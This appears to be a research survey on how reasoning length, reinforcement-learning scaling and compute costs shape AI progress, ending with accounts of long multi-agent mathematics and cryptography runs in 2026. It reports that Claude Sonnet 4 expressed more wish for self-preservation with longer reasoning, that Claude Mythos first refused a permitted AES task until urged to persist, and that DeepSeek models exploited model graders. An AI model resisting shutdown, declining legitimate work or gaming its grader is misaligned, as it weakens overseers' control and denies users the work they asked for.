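Chain length can still help identify correct answers. Zeng and colleagues changed majority voting to favour answers reached by shorter chains as well as by many chains, and it worked substantially better than ordinary majority voting. This works whether length causes the errors or is only correlated with them.

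### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models worse. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In one set of trials, they asked for more reasoning with phrases such as "think harder" and a number of tokens. In the other, they let the model decide when to stop, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length. Only the first method changes how long a model reasons, and the models followed the requested budget loosely.

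The simplest task names two things, such as an apple and an orange, adds between one and five irrelevant probabilities or pieces of code, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. A variant imitates famous puzzles. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7 per cent chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models that reasoned at length tended to recognise the birthday paradox, a well-known problem in probability, and start solving it.

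When the question contained irrelevant probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. With irrelevant code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. These drops occurred when the experimenters asked for longer reasoning, so the confound cannot explain them. With five irrelevant probabilities, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest chains to 30 per cent on its longest when it chose the length itself, but there was no such drop when the experimenters set the budget. Much of the drop when it chose the length may therefore come from attempts that had already gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the probability version and improved with more time on the code version.

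In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included a few students with their real grades, all the models made smaller errors, and Opus 4 continued to rely on study hours at every reasoning length. On logic puzzles with many clues, accuracy fell with reasoning length for Opus 4, o3 and R1 when the experimenters left the length up to the models, but the pattern was mixed when they set a budget.

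Gema and colleagues looked for tasks that models would get wrong, so these results do not show how often longer reasoning does harm. They saw no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Still, real prompts contain irrelevant material, for example when a search tool returns documents only loosely related to the question.

Longer reasoning also changed some of the models' answers about themselves. On questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's replies that expressed no wish for self-preservation fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning budget grew. For o3, the share rose from 72 to 76 per cent. Answers to most other safety questions changed little with length, but a safety test that allows only short reasoning could miss an effect like Sonnet 4's.

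### The best length for a problem

If too little and too much reasoning can both reduce accuracy, there should be a best length in between. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used observations of real models, controlled experiments and a mathematical model to show that accuracy typically rises and then falls as the number of reasoning steps increases. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Chains also became shorter during reinforcement learning as models got more accurate.

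Their explanation is a trade-off. Splitting a task into more steps makes each step easier, but every extra step is another chance to slip. A simplified version shows how this works. Let D be the difficulty of the whole task, t the number of steps, a the model's weakness on hard steps and e its rate of careless slips. Suppose each step fails with probability a(D/t)² + e. When failures are rare, the chance that the whole attempt fails is roughly

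aD²/t + et

which is smallest at t = D√(a/e). With aD² = 1 and e = 0.01, the best number of steps is ten, and the model fails about 18 per cent of the time. With five steps it fails about 23 per cent of the time, and with 40 steps about 35 per cent.

In this version, doubling the difficulty doubles the best length, while improving the model can raise or lower it. If a falls to a quarter because the model can take bigger steps, the best number of steps drops from 10 to 5. If e falls to a quarter because the model makes mistakes less often, the best number rises from 10 to 20. So more capable models need shorter chains only if they improve mainly by taking bigger steps. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length from a different theory and criticises Wu and colleagues for relying on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty.

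*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports the same two patterns in trained models. Qwen2.5-7B settled on longer chains as problems got harder, from GSM8K through the five difficulty levels of MATH. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, larger models settled on shorter chains. A shorter chain from a new model therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped benefiting from reasoning.

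The best reasoning length can vary a lot between requests in the same benchmark. *Brief Is Better* (2026) had a model choose the right software function for each of 200 requests. Accuracy was 44 per cent without reasoning, 64 per cent with 32 tokens and 58 per cent with 64 tokens. Picking the best budget for each request would have raised accuracy to 83.5 per cent. Part of that improvement is luck, because a request counts as solved if the model got it right at any budget. Still, 64 tokens were not too many for every request, even though overall accuracy fell, and some requests needed more.

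Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, propose a stricter limit. They treat a chain of thought as a path that drifts away from the correct one. Each step multiplies the existing error by e^λ and adds random noise with variance σ². If the answer can tolerate a total error of Ψ, the longest useful chain is

N* ≈ (1/2λ) ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

With λ = 0.1 and Ψ a hundred times σ², this gives a limit of about 16 steps. Making the model ten times less noisy raises it only to 27, so reasoning would reach a limit that better models could hardly raise.

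But the wall exists only if errors grow, which Li and colleagues assume happens on complex tasks. If a model corrects itself, so that each step shrinks earlier errors, λ is negative. With λ = −0.1, the accumulated noise levels off at about 5.5 times σ² and stays below the tolerance however long the chain gets. Whether a model corrects itself enough depends on its training and can't be determined from the formula.

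Their experiments also tested two alternatives to a single long chain: taking a majority vote over several attempts and searching through a tree of possible steps. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the accuracy of seven models rose and then fell as the number of attempts or the depth of the search increased. If a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes can lower its score without any build-up of errors.

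Most of the models were older and had not been trained in long reasoning, and the figures are hard to reconcile. One table gives LLaMA-3-70B 12.5 per cent on Omni-MATH with an ordinary chain of thought, and another gives the closely related LLaMA-3.1-70B 76.8 per cent. The paper's proposed remedy is more useful. It summarises the reasoning at intervals and discards the rest. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that deleting old turns helped models without a thinking mode.

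### Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument for a hard ceiling came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
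- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there too. With three pairs, there is a solution in 11 crossings.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

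"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its base model, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

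The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, although they had plenty of their token budget left. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far such models can scale their reasoning.

The reply *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon followed, with acknowledgements that credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer, because models had to list every move and appeared to detect when a list would not fit. This objection is strong for the largest towers. At roughly ten tokens a move, a list for 13 discs takes about 80,000 tokens, which is more than the limit. A list for 12 discs takes about 40,000, but the prompt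 asked for the complete list in both the reasoning and the final answer, which brings the total to about 80,000 again.

Apple's researchers removed towers of more than 12 discs from a revised version of the paper. They also pointed out that the collapse began with much smaller towers. Eight discs need 255 moves, which fit easily within the output limit, but the first mistake came at around the fortieth move. Output limits therefore cannot explain the collapse at eight discs.

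A steady rate of small errors might explain much of it. A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right would finish five discs without a mistake 73 per cent of the time, but eight discs only 8 per cent. Shojaee and colleagues replied that R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. This rules out random slips, but a model can also make mistakes consistently. They also found that giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped, as we would expect if the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps.

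The comment also noted that River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs are impossible with a three-person boat, so models got no credit on puzzles that have no solution. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. However, most models failed from three pairs upwards. Claude got only about four crossings right before its first error, even though it almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Neither output limits nor the number of steps can explain that difference. The researchers suggest that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles of this size because such puzzles are rare on the web.

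Critics also asked why the models were not allowed to use tools, since a short program solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to test reasoning, and that a model could run such a program without understanding the puzzle. That is a fair reason for their design, but it means the result doesn't show what a deployed agent could do if it were allowed to write the program.

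For these models and puzzles, the three regimes still hold after the criticism, and so does the early failure on River Crossing. The fall in thinking tokens was also real, but Apple did not force the models to continue after they stopped, so it doesn't show what they would have achieved by thinking longer. A model might stop early because it estimates that the task is too long, or because its training never rewarded persistence, and neither would be a fundamental limit.

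### What carries over to newly trained models

Training can change the behaviour these curves depend on, as it did when DeepSeek's first reasoning model learned to check its work. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the weakest models lost accuracy when they had to keep reasoning, while several stronger ones gained a little.

The experiments are more useful as a record of how models failed. Models failed to revise wrong answers, abandoned right ones, followed irrelevant details and stopped early on hard problems. More tokens alone fixed none of these failures, so a developer who wants longer reasoning to help has to train the model to avoid them. Tests of a fixed model can't show whether training can keep making longer reasoning useful at an acceptable cost.

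These studies also covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Gema and colleagues allowed up to about 16,000 tokens, Zeng and colleagues 32,000 before the forced revisions, and Apple 64,000. Claude Fable 5 works on tasks that run to millions of tokens. An agent that runs programs as it works can also discover its mistakes in ways that a model prompted only with the word "Wait" could not.

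## Whether the training behind long reasoning is running out

Developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to teach models to reason at length. RLVR rewards attempts whose answers pass an automatic check. If this training reaches a ceiling, the reasoning it produces will too, unless another method takes over. In 2025, some researchers argued that RLVR only brings out abilities a model already has. Others pointed out that the computation it used was growing at a rate that couldn't last.

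### New ability or greater reliability

Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and after RLVR it solves it half the time. The model has become far more useful, but one could argue that it can't do anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR only makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. They compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

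The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base" models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the average success rate rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

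Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read some of the chains of thought. They found at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. They also found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. They concluded that the base model's abilities set the limit for current RLVR. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

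This conclusion depends on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 2.5 to 92 per cent. Most tests would count the problem as newly solved, even though the base model could already solve it on rare occasions.

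Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. When every step must be right, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model finish tasks about ten times as long. Making a model more reliable at steps it already knows can therefore let it complete tasks it used to fail. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from training after pretraining.

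### Longer training and a stricter test

The ProRL project replied in May 2025 that earlier training runs had been too short. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). The model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

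Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found problems with the way researchers had compared such models. The estimates for different values of k come from the same attempts, so a chance difference can affect the curve across a range of k. Length limits also distorted the results. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6 per cent of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2 per cent, and each unfinished attempt counted as wrong. Yang retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

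Yang did find real crossovers in a test with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition mathematics problems absent from one of the models' training data. ProRL's model, which had served as evidence for longer training, led its base by 11.4 percentage points on a single attempt but trailed by 2.1 points after 128, so it had lost some solutions. Another model with 1.5 billion weights showed the same pattern, while two models with 7 billion weights had no statistically supported loss.

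The losses came from a small group of problems. The shared base model solved two AIME problems equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Hard problems became easier on average, but on 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the base model had solved, the trained models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. In four RLVR runs, Yang's own models fell behind their base at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained on written solutions stayed ahead throughout.

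Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training can raise or lower the share of problems a model solves when given many attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. On AIME 2024, the trained model did better with one attempt but solved fewer problems when given many. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

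They also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by the strategy each one used. Training cut the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's attempts at that question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model would never use such a strategy. Cheng and colleagues also proved that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow its range.

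These results suggest that RLVR makes some rare solutions common and loses others, and that the balance between gains and losses depends on the base model and the training problems. They do not support the claim that the base model's ability sets a fixed ceiling.

### What an S-shaped curve can predict

Even if RLVR can teach a model something new, a single training run may level off. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how this happens, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights and a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems. They set 1,000 problems aside for testing and fitted the average success rate R after an amount of computation C with

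R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 30 per cent, A is 61 per cent, B is 2 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The model scores 45.5 per cent after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54.8 after 4,000, 59.2 after 8,000 and 60.5 after 16,000. Successive doublings of computation therefore add about nine, four and one percentage points.

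The formula predicted well in these experiments. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the model's performance followed the predicted curve up to 100,000. Repeated runs of the same method gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

Larger batches of problems and longer chains of thought during training both raised the ceiling, although models with more room to reason improved more slowly at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. In an early version of the method, computing the last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, because the software that generated attempts and the software that updated the weights had been computing slightly different probabilities.

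Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how the algorithm averaged its errors and scaled its rewards, and whether the system kept generating new attempts while it updated the weights. This distinction did not always hold. In the finished method, which already included several other improvements, going back to the less precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model.

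A is therefore the ceiling for one model, one method and one set of problems. We can't infer from it how far RLVR can go when developers change all three, as they do with each new generation of models.

The early part of a training run may not reveal a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 steps of two runs, and both usually fitted almost perfectly. When they continued to step 350, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. They add that Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for its 2026 model Muse Spark, but the middle of an S-shaped curve can also look straight.

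### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford gave a different reason to expect trouble, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A reward that records only success or failure carries little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

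This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.47 bits when p is 0.1 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. The formula does not depend on the length of the attempt, so a model can write a million tokens and still get at most one bit of feedback.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can supply up to about 16 bits of information, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, and Ord estimates that each supplies about three bits for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit for the whole attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If it is a million tokens long, which Ord thinks is reasonable for programming tasks that take a person an hour or two, each token supplies three million times less.

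Training DeepSeek's first reasoning model took about 5.3 million attempts. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards for correct answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, yet the model's AIME score rose about fivefold. Choosing one strategy out of a thousand takes only ten bits. Pass-or-fail rewards can therefore teach a model when to check its work, but they would teach it chemistry very slowly.

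Ord notes that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is. Ord guesses that RLVR makes models very good at the tasks they practise, but that these gains carry over to other subjects less than those from pretraining did.

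### More feedback from each attempt

One remedy is to reward individual steps. If a program could score 50 steps in a 10,000-token attempt, with up to one bit for each, the model would get 50 times as much information. That would still be 600 times less per token than in pretraining, but the scores would also show where an attempt went wrong. However, somebody has to decide which steps were good, and this is difficult because a strange first step may turn out to be essential to a solution.

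Another model can grade work that has no simple answer to check, such as an essay or a research plan. A mark out of ten gives at most 3.3 bits of information, so the main benefit is a wider choice of tasks. But DeepSeek avoided model graders for reasoning problems because its models learned to exploit them. Khatri and colleagues left both step-level rewards and more powerful model graders to future work, so their ceilings do not show how much either would help.

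Distillation is another way around the shortage. Once a model has found a good solution by trial and error, a second model can learn from every token of it. The compute-intensive search still has to succeed, but only once.

A habit that carries over from one subject to another would also make each bit more valuable. This happened only some of the time in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Training on the same mathematics problems improved both Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. The runs were short and the models small by 2026 standards, but the results somewhat support Ord's guess. A developer who wants broad improvement probably has to train on a broad range of tasks.

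### The forecast that fast growth would end

The research organisation Epoch AI looked at the supply of computation in May 2025. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning training as o1 and released it four months after o1. At that rate, reasoning training would grow 1,000-fold a year, while the total computation in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training could grow faster than total computation only while it was a small part of the total.

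Epoch estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost a million dollars. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations in total, at least 170 times as many. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months from R1's level, while the largest runs grew fourfold a year from 10²⁶, it would catch up in about eight to fifteen months. Epoch said that this might take about a year, and that progress in reasoning models might then slow. The starting point was uncertain, since Epoch put R1's reinforcement learning at about 20 per cent of its pretraining computation, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75 per cent for DeepSeek's first reasoning model.

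In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That November, Ord wrote in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The leading laboratories rarely publish such figures, so it is unclear exactly when reinforcement learning matched pretraining across the industry.

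Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, scaling it further becomes expensive. When it uses 1 per cent as much, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9 per cent. When the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord estimated that the first millionfold increase in reinforcement learning had at most doubled the total cost, and that the next would multiply it by about a million.

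Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gave poor returns. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, getting from 20 to 80 through training would take 10,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this estimate rests on a few points read off charts with missing labels. Better methods can also change the rate of improvement. The method developed by Khatri and colleagues gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1.

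The supply of computation has kept growing, but by far less than a thousandfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, another hundredfold increase takes almost three years, compared with eight months at the pace from o1 to o3. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In June 2026, it found that the record for the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

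A laboratory can increase its use of computation faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's use grew fivefold a year while the world's supply grew 2.6 times a year, it would need nearly all of that supply within about three years. Epoch AI also found that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research computation at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest pays for experiments, so larger final runs are only part of the cost of progress.

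The forecast about computation has held up well, as far as public figures can test it. Epoch AI also thought progress might slow, but its index of model capabilities showed no slowdown by November 2025, six months after the forecast. The best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before. Epoch had allowed for this by suggesting that better data and algorithms, rather than computation, might have driven most of the gains. A new base model also raises the limit on what later reinforcement learning can achieve, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems that delayed its pretraining.

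Developers could run out of suitable tasks before they run out of computation. A model learns nothing from problems it always solves, so developers need harder ones as their models improve. Khatri and colleagues went through their 53,000 problems several times and permanently dropped any that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time. Someone also has to write a reliable check for each new problem, and some skills cannot be practised in simulation.

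### Cheaper results and a costly frontier

Long reasoning costs money in use as well as in training, because users pay for the extra tokens on every request. Ord estimated that most of the advantage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came from using about 30 times as many tokens as the model before it. Serving more customers spreads the cost of training, but each request still needs its own tokens.

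However, the price of any particular result falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. In its 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch estimated that prices generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

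Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but that estimate used the price per token and ignored how many tokens a reasoning model writes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 but only about three a year on the harder AIME 2024. Epoch also warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, since these small models tend to be less dependable on other work.

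Spending at the frontier can rise while prices fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks had required more expensive models, even as the price of each fixed score dropped. Suppose the cost of a given task falls sevenfold a year, but a company moves each year to tasks that need ten times as much computation. Its cost per task then rises by about 40 per cent a year. Whether that is too much depends on what the harder task is worth and what a person would charge to do it.

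The world's capacity to run agents is also growing faster than its computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that agent capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6 times.

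## What the longest reasoning runs of 2026 show

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving one mathematics problem, roughly two million times the 64,000-token limit in Apple's puzzle experiments. No single chain of thought was nearly that long. The run combined long reasoning with thousands of parallel agents, software that passed findings between them, and a model newer than any OpenAI had released. We need to know how much each of these contributed to judge whether longer reasoning stops helping at some point.

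### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

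OpenAI divided its agents into groups, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and put this solution in their prompts. Later it used its programming agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and guide further work.

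The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

If 10,000 agents shared the 130 billion tokens equally, each wrote 13 million, or about 41 tokens a second for 88 hours. That would fill the context window of Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen times. The true average was probably lower, because other groups wrote some of the tokens. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens, so between messages an agent wrote on average about as much as the models in the 2025 experiments could write on a whole problem. An idea could still pass through many agents, so the longest chain of dependent steps may have been much longer than any one agent's work.

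The number of parallel agents may have mattered more than how long they ran. By the pass@k formula, if one agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one agent finds it is 2 per cent with 100 independent agents and 86 per cent with 10,000. OpenAI's agents were not independent, because they shared ideas, but sharing also let them build on each other's partial results. Lean can identify a correct proof however many other attempts fail.

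The model was also new, and OpenAI described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was still training it during the run and switched the agents to an improved version partway through. OpenAI did not report what GPT-6 Astra would have achieved with the same agents and tokens, so it is unclear how much of the result came from more reasoning and how much from better weights.

People also influenced the run. OpenAI started it after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of seven famous problems that includes Navier–Stokes. The rumour turned out to be about work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University on a version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity. OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's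 use of its products had helped train its models.

The agents spent another 170 billion tokens on other problems, including the remaining Millennium problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to any of those in September. Companies announce their successes, so these reports show that very long runs can work but not how often they do.

### Smaller teams, notes and checkers

Anthropic's best-documented runs used far fewer agents. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 to find, develop and verify the attack. It cut the expected work of recovering a key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

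Several agents worked together, using programming tools and published research. The person in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Two agents found the key idea. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, but the other worked out how to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. In the 2025 experiments by Zeng and colleagues, models prompted with the word "Wait" to continue on their own mostly repeated themselves, whereas here a second agent disagreed with the first.

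Mythos also made an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. At first it would not try, writing that nothing easy remained to be found in such a heavily studied cipher. It changed its approach only after a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems. It then worked for three days with only three substantive prompts, each telling it to keep looking for something new and important. One agent read what earlier agents had found, proposed and rejected several ideas, found the main one, and wrote a report that later agents used.

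The AES result bears on Apple's finding that models cut their reasoning short on the hardest puzzles. The model refused early on but got much further when told to persist, so its refusal did not mark the limit of its ability. Developers have started to build such encouragement into their prompts. Scientific American describes an OpenAI prompt that led to a proof and included an instruction to delegate work to as many as 64 parallel agents. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the effort.

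An unreleased version of Claude did something similar on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas in its first attempt and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. It raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. Both attempts used the same model, but the second differed in length, organisation and use of the computer, and any of these could explain its success.

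The longest of these runs in elapsed time checked a known result. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote a complete, computer-checked proof of the theorem in about eleven days in August 2026. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, and a shared platform recorded which parts of the proof depended on which others. This record let agents find and reuse finished pieces without keeping the whole proof in their context windows.

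| Run | Time | Agents | Output tokens or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | About 10,000 at once | 130 billion tokens |
| HAWK | 60 hours | Several | About $100,000 |
| Weakened AES | More than a week | A series of agents | One billion tokens, about $100,000 |
| Zeros of the Riemann function | A day and a half for the second attempt | About 60 | 31 million tokens over both attempts |
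| Fermat's Last Theorem | About 11 days | Dozens | About 6 billion tokens |

The AES figures work out to about $100 per million output tokens, including all other costs. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost $13 million. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The best evidence for what a model can do without such a team comes from two other OpenAI results. In July 2025, an experimental model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad under exam conditions, in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* notes that this model may itself have been a system of several agents. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns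 how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says it had not built the system specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies.

The clearest case of autonomy is the work on 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for many variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis both gave faster algorithms for it. Anthropic says that its model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's model found its own proof the same day and verified it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

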